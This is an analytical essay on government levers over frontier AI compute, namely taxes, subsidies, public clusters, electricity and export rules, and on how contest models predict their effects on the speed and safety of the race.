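# Compute Prices and Public Compute as Government Levers on the AI Race

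## Compute, races and the levers a government holds

Compute is the computing power that companies use to build and run AI models. It comes from chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that powers them. Compute is the main input for companies that train the most capable models, and governments can influence both what those companies pay for it and who else gets it. Several governments already pay for computing clusters for researchers, and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips. Further proposals include taxes on compute, cheaper electricity for data centres, rules for firms that rent out chips, and rationing.

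Some supporters of such measures hope to speed up AI development at home, while others hope to slow it down or make it safer. The effects are hard to predict because a few companies are racing one another, and a measure that changes what one of them pays also changes what its rivals find worth doing.

### What compute is and who holds it

Training is the long calculation in which a model learns from data. Inference is running the finished model each time a customer makes a request. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that customers ask for so many answers that inference takes up most AI compute overall. The distinction between the two has since become less clear. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes how "reasoning" models use extra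 compute when answering, so developers can now improve performance by adding compute at inference as well as in training.

A different division is more useful for questions about races. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), splits a developer's compute into serving customers, research that makes models more capable (performance compute), and research that makes them less likely to cause harm (safety compute). All three draw on the same chips, so a chip busy with one is not available for the others.

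The natural unit of compute is the chip-hour, one chip working for one hour. A training run on 10,000 chips for 90 days takes 21.6 million chip-hours and would cost about $43 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. Chips differ in computing power, so Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, converts them into equivalents of one common model, Nvidia's H100.

The leading developers, meaning the few companies that train the most capable models, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. OpenAI rents nearly all its compute, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic also rents nearly all its compute, mainly from Amazon and Google, so Google supplies a direct rival. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI divisions presumably run mostly on chips that their parent companies own, and xAI owned most of the compute it used before SpaceX bought the company,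 according to Epoch AI. A charge on rented compute would therefore raise Anthropic's bills but miss much of the compute Google DeepMind uses.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute. But most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues. A government that changes the general price of compute therefore affects many users who are not in the race.

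Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make $720–740 billion of capital investments in 2026, according to the October tally in Charles Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Not all of that money will buy AI chips, and the companies will rent out some of the chips they do buy. The total indicates the size of the market a government has to influence, but it is a poor measure of what the race costs.

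### Why governments act on compute at all

Sastry and colleagues gave the general case its fullest early statement, though they credit T. Hwang with outlining it in 2018. They argue that the other things a developer needs, namely data, algorithms and trained models, are hard for a government to control because they are easy to copy and share. Compute is physical, so a supplier can refuse to hand over a chip. Large clusters fill big buildings and draw a lot of power, so outsiders can detect them. Anyone can count chips and measure what they do. A handful of firms dominate the key steps in making chips, so a government has few companies to monitor.

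Sastry and colleagues argue that these properties could let a government do three things through compute: see who is developing what, change who gets compute and for which purposes, and enforce rules by withholding it. The levers below mostly do the second.

Sastry and colleagues themselves list several weak points in the case. The amount of compute behind a model is only a rough guide to its capabilities. Some dangerous systems, in biology for instance, may need little compute. Whoever allocates compute gains a great deal of power. Better algorithms also weaken any fixed limit over time. BlueDot Impact cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability halves every eight months. At that rate, in two years a model within today's limit could match one that now needs eight times that much compute. This seems to me a small problem for subsidies and prices, which a government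 can revise each year, but a serious one for caps.

### Speed and safety in a race

Race intensity has two parts: the speed of the race, which is how much compute developers put into performance, and how far they cut safety to do so. The two are distinct because developers buy more or less compute as its price changes, so speed and safety can fall together. They would be the same thing if a developer had a fixed stock of chips and no customers, because every chip-hour it added to performance would then come out of safety.

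Suppose that two developers each use 80 million chip-hours for performance and 20 million for safety. Compute then becomes more expensive, and each cuts back to 60 million for performance and 10 million for safety. This slows development, but it makes the race safer only if the weaker model needs less than 10 million chip-hours of safety work to be as safe as the stronger model was with 20 million. The race becomes safer if the weaker model needs 8 million, for example, but less safe if it needs 15 million.

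These invented figures represent what researchers call the safety tax: how strongly higher performance lowers safety for a given amount of safety compute. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) used this idea to model compute prices and found that more expensive compute can raise or lower safety, depending on the size of the safety tax.

Delay also creates risk. Gan separates the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, which builds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Slower development gives safety researchers more time to learn before each step, but it also exposes everyone to the present, imperfectly safe model for longer. With Gan's baseline numbers, the learning matters more, and delay lowers the total risk. In a simpler version, where models of every capability are equally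 dangerous to use and training adds no danger, delay only lengthens the exposure.

A policy can also target safety without limiting speed. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that sets no limit on how fast they develop AI. Gan concludes that the audits may lower risk but will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speeding up as it did before.

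### A contest between two developers

In a contest model, each developer's chance of winning a prize, such as commercial leadership, depends on its performance relative to its rivals'. Suppose two developers, A and B, have equal compute and choose only how to divide it between safety and performance. A careful developer reaches a performance of 1, while a fast one moves compute out of safety and reaches 2. Each developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance, so a fast developer beats a careful one two times in three.

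Suppose the prize is worth 100 and a disaster would destroy it for both sides. The chance of disaster is 10 percent if both are careful, 25 percent if only one is fast, and 40 percent if both are fast. The table shows each side's expected payoff.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A 45, B 45 (disaster 10%) | A 25, B 50 (disaster 25%) |
| A is fast | A 50, B 25 (disaster 25%) | A 30, B 30 (disaster 40%) |

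If both developers are careful, each has half of a 90 percent chance at 100, which is worth 45. If only A goes fast, it has two thirds of a 75 percent chance, which is worth 50. If B is already fast, A gets 30 by going fast and 25 by staying careful. B faces the same payoffs, so each goes fast whatever the other does, and both end up with 30 although they would prefer 45. This outcome is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer can gain by changing only its own.

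To stop both developers from going fast, a government has to change their payoffs. In this table, a charge of 6 on going fast would be enough, because going fast gains a developer only 5 whatever the other does. A charge of 4 would raise money without changing either developer's choice. Real developers choose from a range of speeds, so they would respond less abruptly. A higher price for all compute would not change either choice in the table, because a careful developer and a fast one use the same amount. It could work only by changing how much compute each developer buys, which the table leaves out.

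Whether competing developers race also depends on how dangerous racing is. If disaster had a 35 percent chance with one fast developer and a 60 percent chance with two, going fast would no longer be the better choice for either developer, whatever the other did. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses firms that choose how quickly to advance while safety research catches up, and likewise finds that the equilibrium depends on the level of danger. In its model, when the hazard is low, racing at full speed is an equilibrium, and firms that start level cannot sustain a slower joint pace permanently.

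The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is cautious about how far competition shapes what real companies do. It says that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages", and that there is limited evidence on how well voluntary safety measures last. In Gan's model, the period in which AI comes to surpass top human experts lasts 18 months when three companies race, and 69 months under a common rule on research. But Gan assumes the 18 months and sets the strength of the contest so that the companies choose to race at that speed. The calculation shows how much a common rule could matter if developers race this hard, but it is not evidence that they do.

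### The levers

A government has roughly six ways to act on compute.

- A subsidy or tax changes the price a developer pays per chip-hour.
- A public cluster, which a government owns or rents, increases the quantity of compute that chosen users can get, usually free or below the market price.
- Electricity policy works on price through power tariffs and on quantity through grid connections, without which a data centre cannot run.
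- Rules for cloud providers, the firms that rent out chips, limit who may rent and how much, and so act mainly on quantity.
- Rationing sets quantities directly, by permit, quota or queue.
- A safety condition ties compute, a subsidy, a site or a grid connection to a safety practice, and changes the terms of access without necessarily changing price or quantity.

Limiting the supply of compute also tends to raise its price. Sastry and colleagues consider a quota on the number of AI chips that manufacturers may produce each year, and expect it to make compute more expensive, with most harm to users who already struggle to afford it. They also expect higher prices from a "compute reserve", in which a government buys up most new leading chips and releases them at a pace it chooses. In practice, a government that sets a tax knows the charge beforehand but has to guess how much less compute developers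 will buy, whereas with a quota it knows the amount and has to guess the price.

### What a government may want

One aim is to win the race, or at least to keep a national lead. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, treats a lead over China as a US security interest and recommends building more AI infrastructure at home while limiting China's access to chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, argue that restraint would mean losing ground to competitors.

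Sastry and colleagues argue for wider access to compute for universities, start-ups and poorer countries, which cannot outbid large companies for chips. Public programmes such as the US National AI Research Resource are meant to provide this. Part of the argument is that oversight suffers when academics lack the compute to check what companies claim about their models.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called in 2023 for a pause in some AI development. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar case for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. The usual objection is that a company that slows down alone lets a rival take the lead. This is true in the table above, where A loses 5 by being careful on its own.

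A government can want safer AI without wanting slower development. The argument for government action is that much of the harm from AI falls on third parties, so companies have too little reason to prevent it, a point made in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. CNAS proposes that governments attach basic safety and security conditions to their approvals of AI infrastructure. It also acknowledges that this is in tension with its wish for a national lead, because trying to stay ahead can lead to safety being neglected.

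No single lever can serve all four aims. Cheap compute for everyone helps with winning and with access, but works against anyone who wants a slower race. A general tax may slow the leading developers, but it will probably affect university laboratories first. A measure can also fully achieve one aim without affecting the others. A public cluster of 10,000 H100 chips would greatly expand the research a country's academics can attempt, but it would give OpenAI no reason to change its plans, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, some 170 times as much.

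## Whether a government can change what developers pay

A compute measure can affect the race only if it changes the price or quantity of the compute that leading developers use. Many measures would have little effect on either. A government may act on only a small part of the cost, or on a part of the market where those developers buy little. Even if it subsidizes the right chips, their suppliers can end up with the money.

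### What a chip-hour costs

Most of the cost of a chip-hour is hardware. Epoch AI modelled a typical one-gigawatt American data centre, owned by a large cloud company and filled with Nvidia's GB200 systems, and put its cost at $8.5 million per megawatt per year. One megawatt powers about 480 similar chips, judging by the cluster sizes in *The Great GPU Shortage*, a market report by SemiAnalysis, which tracks chips and data centres. That works out to about $2 per chip-hour, including the cost of capital but no further profit.

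The table gives a rough breakdown of the $2, based on an electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and on Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, which puts servers at 60 percent of the total.

| Part of the cost | Share | Per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, including the AI chips | 60% | $1.20 |
| Networking, building, substation, land | 29% | $0.60 |
| Electricity | 7% | $0.14 |
| Maintenance, staff, taxes, water | 4% | $0.07 |

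Halving the price of electricity would cut a developer's costs by about 3.5 percent. A 6 percent sales tax on servers would raise them by about the same amount, though most American states currently exempt data-centre equipment. How long the servers last affects costs far more than either. Epoch AI puts the cost of the whole site at $8.5 billion a year, but this falls to about $7 billion if the computing equipment lasts seven years and rises to about $13 billion if it lasts three.

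Buildings and electrical equipment outlast servers, so they make up a larger share of upfront spending than of annualized cost. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that mechanical and electrical systems make up close to a third of capital spending.

The owner adds a margin to this cost, and the margin varies widely. In November 2026 Nvidia's B300, a chip of the same generation, rented for $7.19 per hour on an index quoted in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, more than three times the modelled cost. The model predates a sharp rise in server prices, but even if servers cost 45 percent more, a chip-hour would cost only about $2.55. Scarcity probably explains most of the gap. Owners earn much less on long contracts, most of which return between 10 and 20 percent a year,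 according to SemiAnalysis.

### How the leading developers buy

Compute made up about 70 percent of Anthropic's spending in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Of the $9.7 billion total, $4.1 billion went to compute for research and training and $2.7 billion to compute for serving customers. The share was 57 percent at MiniMax and just over 60 percent at Z.ai, two Chinese developers that published detailed accounts when they went public. The Anthropic figures are less certain because they come from press reports of the company's projections. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* leaves out OpenAI because clear accounts were not available, but suggests that compute was the largest expense there too.

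A price change of a few percent is thus a lot of money to a developer, but it may have little effect on how fast the developer progresses. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year. If prices rose 10 percent and Anthropic kept to its planned budget, it would get 9 percent fewer chip-hours. Its spending growth would make up the loss in about 25 days.

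Contracts add a delay for developers that rent their compute, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. SemiAnalysis divides the rental market by length of contract:

- AI developers dominate contracts of four to five years, often for 24,000 chips or more at a time.
- Smaller developers and other companies mostly rent for one to three years.
- Rentals of under three months, including chips rented by the hour, are largely leftover capacity.

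A subsidy or tax that changes today's rents may not reach a developer with a five-year contract until the developer renews or needs more chips. But the leading developers are far from fully insulated from current prices, because they keep needing more chips, renewing old contracts and adding shorter ones. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, possibly well above the usual price. Contract terms are private, so a government cannot easily find out how much of a developer's compute is exposed to current prices.

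### Rents and shortages in 2025 and 2026

Rents for AI chips fell for more than two years and then rose. A one-year contract for an H100 cost $2.70 to $3.40 per hour in early 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025, according to the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. By March 2026 the typical price had risen almost 40 percent, from $1.70 to $2.35. H100s for rent by the hour had sold out by February and were still sold out in April.

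From January to October 2026, rents rose 160 percent for Nvidia's H200 and 120 percent for its B200, compared with 35 percent for the older H100, according to market data in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

The main cause was demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) informally estimates that the world's capacity to run AI models is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. Suppliers could not catch up because several of their inputs were scarce. SemiAnalysis found that some types of memory chip were selling for four to five times their price a year earlier, and that prices for gas turbines and data-centre space were rising. The research firm TrendForce expects memory supply to stay tight through 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*. The same article reports that large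 technology companies can secure supplies through long-term agreements, while start-ups and small cloud providers may pay more.

The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported in *ارتفاع كبير في أسعار خوادم الذكاء الاصطناعي* that server makers such as Dell and Lenovo have raised prices by 25 to 30 percent, and sometimes 45 percent, between signing a contract and delivering the servers. Buyers kept accepting these increases, but SemiAnalysis describes cloud firms that delayed or abandoned new clusters when servers became too expensive, which made the shortage worse.

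### Who keeps a subsidy

The share of a subsidy that reaches buyers depends on how strongly each side of the market responds to price. Economists measure this with elasticities. A supply elasticity of 0.2 means that suppliers offer 0.2 percent more when the price they receive rises by 1 percent. A demand elasticity of 1.0 means that buyers want 1 percent more when the price they pay falls by 1 percent. For a small subsidy in a competitive market, with both elasticities written as positive numbers:

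**buyers' share = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)**

If a chip-hour costs $3 and a government pays 30 cents towards each one, suppliers receive 30 cents more than buyers pay. The extra compute suppliers offer has to match the extra buyers want. Since buyers respond to price five times as strongly as suppliers do, the suppliers' price has to change five times as much. Suppliers therefore receive 25 cents more and buyers pay 5 cents less, so the buyers' share of the subsidy is 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or about 17 percent.

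The amount of compute rises by only 1.7 percent. In a market of 100 million chip-hours, the government would spend about $30.5 million to add 1.7 million chip-hours, or roughly $18 per added chip-hour.

These elasticities are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them. The next table keeps the subsidy at 10 percent of the price.

| Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity | Buyers' share | Extra compute |
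|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 17% | 1.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 50% | 1.0% |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 67% | 6.7% |

The middle row may be closest to 2026, since SemiAnalysis calls demand "relatively inelastic (for now)". Buyers would then keep half the money, but even less new compute would appear, because they would want little more at the lower price. The bottom row is more plausible over several years, once manufacturers can build factories. A subsidy that manufacturers expect to last would therefore do more than a one-year scheme of the same size.

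The formula also assumes many competing suppliers. CNAS finds that the market for chips and data centres is concentrated and that suppliers fund their own customers through circular financing deals. If a supplier keeps part of a subsidy, some of that money could therefore return to a developer as investment. Some could also pass further up the supply chain, to whoever makes the scarcest component. According to Epoch AI, memory now accounts for 63 percent of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52 percent in early 2024, so memory makers are well placed to capture some of the subsidy.

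A tax works the same way in reverse. With the first row's elasticities, a 30-cent tax would raise the buyers' price by only 5 cents, and suppliers would pay the other 25 cents, so a general tax would do little to slow developers during a shortage. A tax on rented compute alone could even help Google DeepMind, because Google would earn less from renting chips to Anthropic and would have more reason to keep them for itself.

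### Moving compute between users

Most real subsidies go to chosen users, which changes the result. During a shortage, these subsidies mostly shift compute to the favoured users and add little to the total supply. Suppose those users buy a tenth of all compute and the elasticities are again 0.2 and 1.0. They can now outbid everyone else, so they keep about 92 percent of the subsidy. But of every 11 chip-hours they gain, nine come from other users and two from new supply.

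Restrictions can move compute in the same way. In November 2026 the United States began requiring permission for shipments of advanced chips to four countries in South-east Asia, and announced a clampdown on data centres that rent restricted chips to Chinese firms. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres then started looking for American customers, and that the rent for a B300 fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19. The figures and the explanation come from the head of Liquid Compute, a start-up building an exchange for compute, who also said that prices had already slipped during October, so the rule can account for only part of the fall.

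The price in China rose instead. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that a rack of B300 chips worth about $600,000 elsewhere sold there for $2.8 million. The rack costs the same to make in either case, so the difference reflects what buyers will pay for access.

### Subsidies that go to a model provider

A government can also subsidise a model's developer and hope that the developer's customers benefit, as several Chinese cities do. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) modelled this in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, with one provider and two competing firms that build products on its model. Each firm pays the provider to fine-tune the model (train it further on the firm's own data) and pays again whenever a consumer uses the product.

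The quality of a firm's product is *α + V*, where *α* is the quality of the provider's model and *V* is the amount of data the firm uses. Fine-tuning costs the provider *cV²* in compute, so each further unit of data costs more than the last. The firm's cost of preparing the data rises in a similar way. A subsidy at rate *x* lowers the provider's compute cost to *(1 − x)cV²*.

The provider responds by cutting its fine-tuning fee. The firms use more data and their products improve, which attracts more customers. But the provider can then charge more for each use of the model. The provider and consumers always gain from the subsidy. The two firms lose when the compute cost *c* is above a threshold. At high cost they do little fine-tuning, so a lower fee saves them little, while they still pay more to prepare data and to run the model.

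The subsidy is worth its cost to the government only when compute and data preparation are both fairly cheap. Even then, raising the subsidy rate increases the net benefit only up to a point. Beyond that, the net benefit shrinks and eventually turns negative because the extra fine-tuning costs the government more than consumers gain.

Qian and colleagues expect subsidies to become more worthwhile as compute costs fall over time, but the price rises of 2026 have the opposite effect. This is awkward for a government, since firms are most likely to ask for help when compute is expensive. The paper's economic model holds the quality of the provider's own AI model fixed and includes no rival provider, so it can show who keeps the money but can't predict the speed or safety of a race.

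Subsidising the customer directly does not avoid the problem. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a developer may keep its fee low at first so that a customer gains experience with its model and stays when a rival arrives. A subsidy for using the model makes a high fee more attractive to the developer, which can raise its fee by more than the subsidy. The customer then pays more than before, even after the subsidy, so the buyer's share of the subsidy is negative. Under other conditions, a small subsidy benefits the customer, consumers and both developers.

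### Signs that a measure has missed its target

If chip rental prices rise after a subsidy begins and the total number of chips does not, suppliers have probably kept the subsidy. Both changes should be compared with what would have happened without it. Rental prices can rise for other reasons, as the H100's did when demand surged and cloud firms held back new clusters. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was already growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so a subsidy has added compute only if growth exceeds that rate. The count should be global, because a country can gain chips that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

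The apparent effect of a policy also depends on the choice of price index. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October 2026 an H100 cost $2.74 per hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53. A government that chooses its index after the policy takes effect can pick the one that best supports the verdict it wants.

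The leading developers' plans are the most direct evidence of whether a measure has affected the race. OpenAI's president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and the company forecast that its data-centre capacity would grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to more than 10 in 2027, according to Epoch AI. A subsidy of $1 billion, even if OpenAI kept all of it, would cover 2 percent of the 2026 bill. If a measure leaves such forecasts unchanged, it has not affected the race, though it may have helped other users. A tax that failed in this way would reduce suppliers' profits but barely change rents or the developers' plans.

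## Predicting the effect of one price for everyone

If a tax or subsidy does change what every leading developer pays for a chip-hour, its effect on speed is fairly easy to predict, because developers buy less compute when it costs more. Its effect on safety depends on the size of the safety tax, for which there is only indirect evidence.

### Price and speed

The simplest case is a contest for a fixed prize in which only compute matters. There are n developers, the prize is worth V, and each chip-hour costs r. If one developer buys x chip-hours and its rivals together buy y, its chance of winning is x ÷ (x + y), so its expected profit is:

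**V · x ÷ (x + y) − r · x**

One more chip-hour adds V · y ÷ (x + y)² to the expected prize and costs r, and the developer keeps buying until the two are equal. Since the developers are identical, in equilibrium each buys the same amount. The rivals' total is then (n − 1)x, and the condition becomes V(n − 1) ÷ (n²x) = r. Solving for x gives each developer's purchase:

**x = V(n − 1) ÷ (n²r)**

Doubling the price therefore halves the compute each developer buys and leaves its spending, r · x, unchanged. With three developers, a prize of $90 billion and a price of $2 per chip-hour, each developer buys 10 billion chip-hours for $20 billion. At $4, each buys 5 billion chip-hours for the same $20 billion. Spending stays the same because a developer's odds depend only on how its compute compares with its rivals', so if all three halve their purchases, each still has a one-in-three chance of winning.

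Halving compute lowers performance by 29 percent if performance grows with the square root of compute. The loss in time can be smaller still. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) again assumes an 18-month period in which AI comes to surpass top human experts. Halving the compute for capability research throughout that period delays its end by 4.1 months. The delay would be 7.5 months if the developer's total compute were not also doubling every six months. A permanent doubling of the price, far more than any tax now under discussion would achieve, might therefore cause a delay of about four months in this scenario.

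The formula also depends on the prize staying fixed. Only the ratio of price to prize matters, so if both double, developers buy as much compute as before. The rise in rents in 2026 is therefore a poor test of what a tax would do, because demand drove it, and developers who expect larger rewards will pay more without slowing down.

The contest leaves out the fact that real developers also serve customers. Gan reads Anthropic's registration statement as showing that compute for paying customers made up at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. A developer could respond to a higher price partly by serving fewer customers, and its research would then slow less than the formula implies.

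### Adding safety to the contest

To predict what happens to safety, a model has to let developers choose how to divide their compute. Jensen and colleagues do this by having each developer buy two amounts at the same price r: performance compute, Xₚ, and safety compute, Xₛ. Performance p follows a power law:

**p = B · Xₚ^β**

B is the developer's productivity, and β is the percentage rise in performance from 1 percent more performance compute. Safety s has a similar formula, except that performance counts against it:

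**s = A · Xₛ^α ÷ p^θ**

A is productivity at safety work, and α is the percentage rise in s from 1 percent more safety compute. The safety tax θ is the percentage fall in s when performance rises by 1 percent. θ can be negative if better systems are easier to make safe.

s is the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster. Odds of 4 mean that a safe outcome is four times as likely as a disaster, so the probability of a safe outcome is s ÷ (1 + s), or 80 percent. In the main version of the model, every developer can cause a disaster independently, and the chance of no disaster at all, σ, is the product of these probabilities. If two developers each have odds of 4, σ is 64 percent. In an alternative version, only the winner can cause a disaster.

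As in the plain contest, a developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of total performance. The winner receives a prize of 1 if there is no disaster. If there is one, nobody gets the prize and each developer bears a cost d. In the main version, a developer's expected payoff is:

**σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xₛ + Xₚ)**

Each developer chooses Xₛ and Xₚ to maximize this, given the others' choices. Jensen and colleagues claim that, for identical developers, a higher price makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ > α/β (Claim 1).

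If a price rise makes developers cut safety compute and performance compute by 1 percent each, the cut in safety compute lowers the odds s by α percent. The cut in performance compute lowers performance by β percent, which raises s by θβ percent. The outcome is safer if θβ is larger than α, which is the same condition as θ > α/β. With α and β both at 0.5, halving all compute raises s by 19 percent if θ is 1.5 and lowers it by 16 percent if θ is 0.5.

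This argument is not a proof, because in equilibrium developers do not cut both kinds of compute equally. Jensen and colleagues could not solve the full model algebraically, so they wrote a program that lets each developer respond to the other's last choice until neither wants to change. They ran it for many combinations of parameters and accepted a claim if it held at every point they tested. They describe the results as "robust observations about the model's behavior", which allows for exceptions between the tested points.

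The paper's introduction mistakenly states that safety rises with price when safety responds more strongly to safety spending than to performance spending. Claim 1 and the equations give the opposite condition, as does Jensen's own plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*. A reader who takes policy advice from the introduction would get every recommendation about price backwards.

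### A worked case with two developers

The equations become manageable if the two developers are identical, their disaster risks are independent, α and β are both 0.5, B is 1, and a developer loses only the prize in a disaster. Each developer's expected winnings are then σ/2.

Spending 1 percent more on safety compute raises s by 0.5 percent, which raises the chance of no disaster by 0.5 ÷ (1 + s) percent. A developer buys safety compute until the cost of that extra 1 percent equals the gain in expected winnings, so:

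**r · Xₛ = s² ÷ (4(1 + s)³)**

One percent more performance compute raises performance by 0.5 percent. This increases the developer's chance of winning by 0.25 percent, but it also lowers s and so the chance that there is a prize to win. Balancing cost against the net gain gives:

**r · Xₚ = s²(1 + s − 2θ) ÷ (8(1 + s)³)**

Putting both amounts into the formula for s links the price to the safety odds:

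- With θ = 1.5, **r = s⁶(s − 2)³ ÷ (32A⁴(1 + s)³)**
- With θ = 0.5, **r = A⁴ ÷ (2s³(1 + s)³)**

A safer outcome needs a higher price when θ is 1.5, because r then rises with s, and a lower price when θ is 0.5. For example, raising each developer's odds from 4 to 5 increases the chance of no disaster from 64 to 69 percent. To achieve this, a government needs a price about 7.5 times higher if θ is 1.5, or about 3.4 times lower if θ is 0.5. Neither figure depends on A. The table also shows the effect of doubling the price, and what happens to speed.

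| θ | Change in compute price | Chance of no disaster | Performance | Share of compute spent on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Doubles | 64% → 66% | −25% | 50% → 46% |
| 1.5 | Rises 7.5-fold | 64% → 69% | −57% | 50% → 40% |
| 0.5 | Doubles | 64% → 61% | −32% | 33% → 36% |
| 0.5 | Falls 3.4-fold | 64% → 69% | +95% | 33% → 29% |

Doubling the price slows development whether θ is high or low, but it improves safety only when θ is high. A government can therefore be fairly confident that raising the price will slow the race, but not that it will make the race safer.

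The share of compute that developers devote to safety is a bad guide to whether the tax makes the outcome safer. When the price doubles and θ is 1.5, developers devote a smaller share to safety, but the outcome is safer because weaker systems need less safety work. When θ is 0.5, they devote a larger share, but the outcome is more dangerous.

Realistic price changes also have small effects on safety. A 10 percent price rise raises the chance of no disaster by about a quarter of a percentage point if θ is 1.5, and lowers it by about half a point if θ is 0.5. The starting point of 64 percent is arbitrary, and a different one would change these numbers, but a tax of a few percent is unlikely to affect safety much in this model.

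The results for the two values of θ differ most when compute is very cheap. As the price approaches zero with θ at 0.5, developers can afford so much safety compute that disaster becomes very unlikely. With θ at 1.5, the chance of avoiding disaster instead falls towards 44 percent. It goes no lower because, at that point, extra performance hurts a developer as much by reducing safety as it helps by improving the odds of winning.

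A higher price can also benefit the developers. With θ at 1.5, the 7.5-fold rise increases each one's expected profit from 25.6 to 27.5 percent of the prize. Each pays more for compute, but the higher price also holds back its rival and makes it more likely that there will be a prize left to win.

### What is known about the safety tax

To use Claim 1, a government needs to know whether θ is larger than α/β. The evidence is indirect, and most of what was available to Jensen and colleagues dates from 2022 or earlier.

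The evidence is strongest for β. Experiments on language models and on programs that play board games found that performance rises as a power of the compute used. But the experiments measured test scores and prediction errors, whereas β in the model concerns whatever wins the contest, such as customers or a technical lead. A small improvement in a test score might decide the race or make no difference to it.

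For safety, Jensen and colleagues cited two papers on language assistants, from 2021 and 2022, which found power laws on some safety benchmarks. The 2022 paper, by Bai and others, also found that helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as models grew, which Jensen and colleagues took as a sign that cheaper compute might sometimes make AI safer. But those experiments measured the effect of making a model larger, whereas α describes the effect of using more compute for safety research while leaving the model as capable as before. If anything, the experiments suggest a low or negative θ for the harms that the benchmarks cover.

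More recent work on supervision points to a higher θ. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) studied whether weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones, a method developers may need once systems outperform their human overseers. It tested this in four games where an overseer tries to catch or out-argue a more capable system, and rated players on the Elo scale used in chess. When the overseer was 400 points behind in general capability, oversight succeeded 51.7 percent of the time in a debating game, 13.5 percent in Mafia (a game of hidden identities), 10.0 percent in a task of finding hidden flaws in code, and 9.4 percent in a war game. Success rates fell further when the supervised systems were stronger.

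This is the pattern we would expect if safety gets harder as performance improves. We cannot calculate θ from it, because 400 Elo points do not correspond to any particular percentage rise in performance, and developers have other ways to make systems safe. The results also vary widely between games, which suggests that θ depends on the kind of danger.

Market pressure can work in the opposite direction. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars. Few people will buy one unless it is both capable and safe, so the safety tax is low. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a related mechanism, in which firms that build products on an AI model bear some of the costs when it is unsafe. These firms will pay more for a safer model, so the provider invests in safety to charge them more. Competition between the firms generally raises that investment. These incentives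 are a reason to expect a low θ for failures that hurt paying customers, but a much weaker reason where the victims are third parties or a disaster would affect everyone.

The other part of the condition, α/β, may be small. Much safety work is people studying existing models, and chips may add fairly little to it. Gan assumes that half of a developer's safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the rest grows with the square root of the share of compute spent on it. Doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent would then speed up safety learning by only about a fifth. If these assumptions are roughly right, a higher price would slow capability research more than safety research.

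How developers divide their compute between safety and performance is another clue to the effect of a price rise. According to Gan, Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of 2026, based on labels it applied on a best-effort basis. In the two-developer model, the ratio of safety to performance compute is 2(α/β) ÷ (1 + s − 2θ). If s is 4 and θ is 0.5, a 6 percent share implies that α/β is about 0.13. That is well below θ, so a price rise would make the outcome safer even with a fairly low safety tax.

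Other explanations fit the 6 percent just as well. Developers would also choose that share if α and β were equal and they believed each developer had about a 97 percent chance of causing no disaster. A higher price would then help only if θ exceeded 1. One week of approximate labels from one company is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

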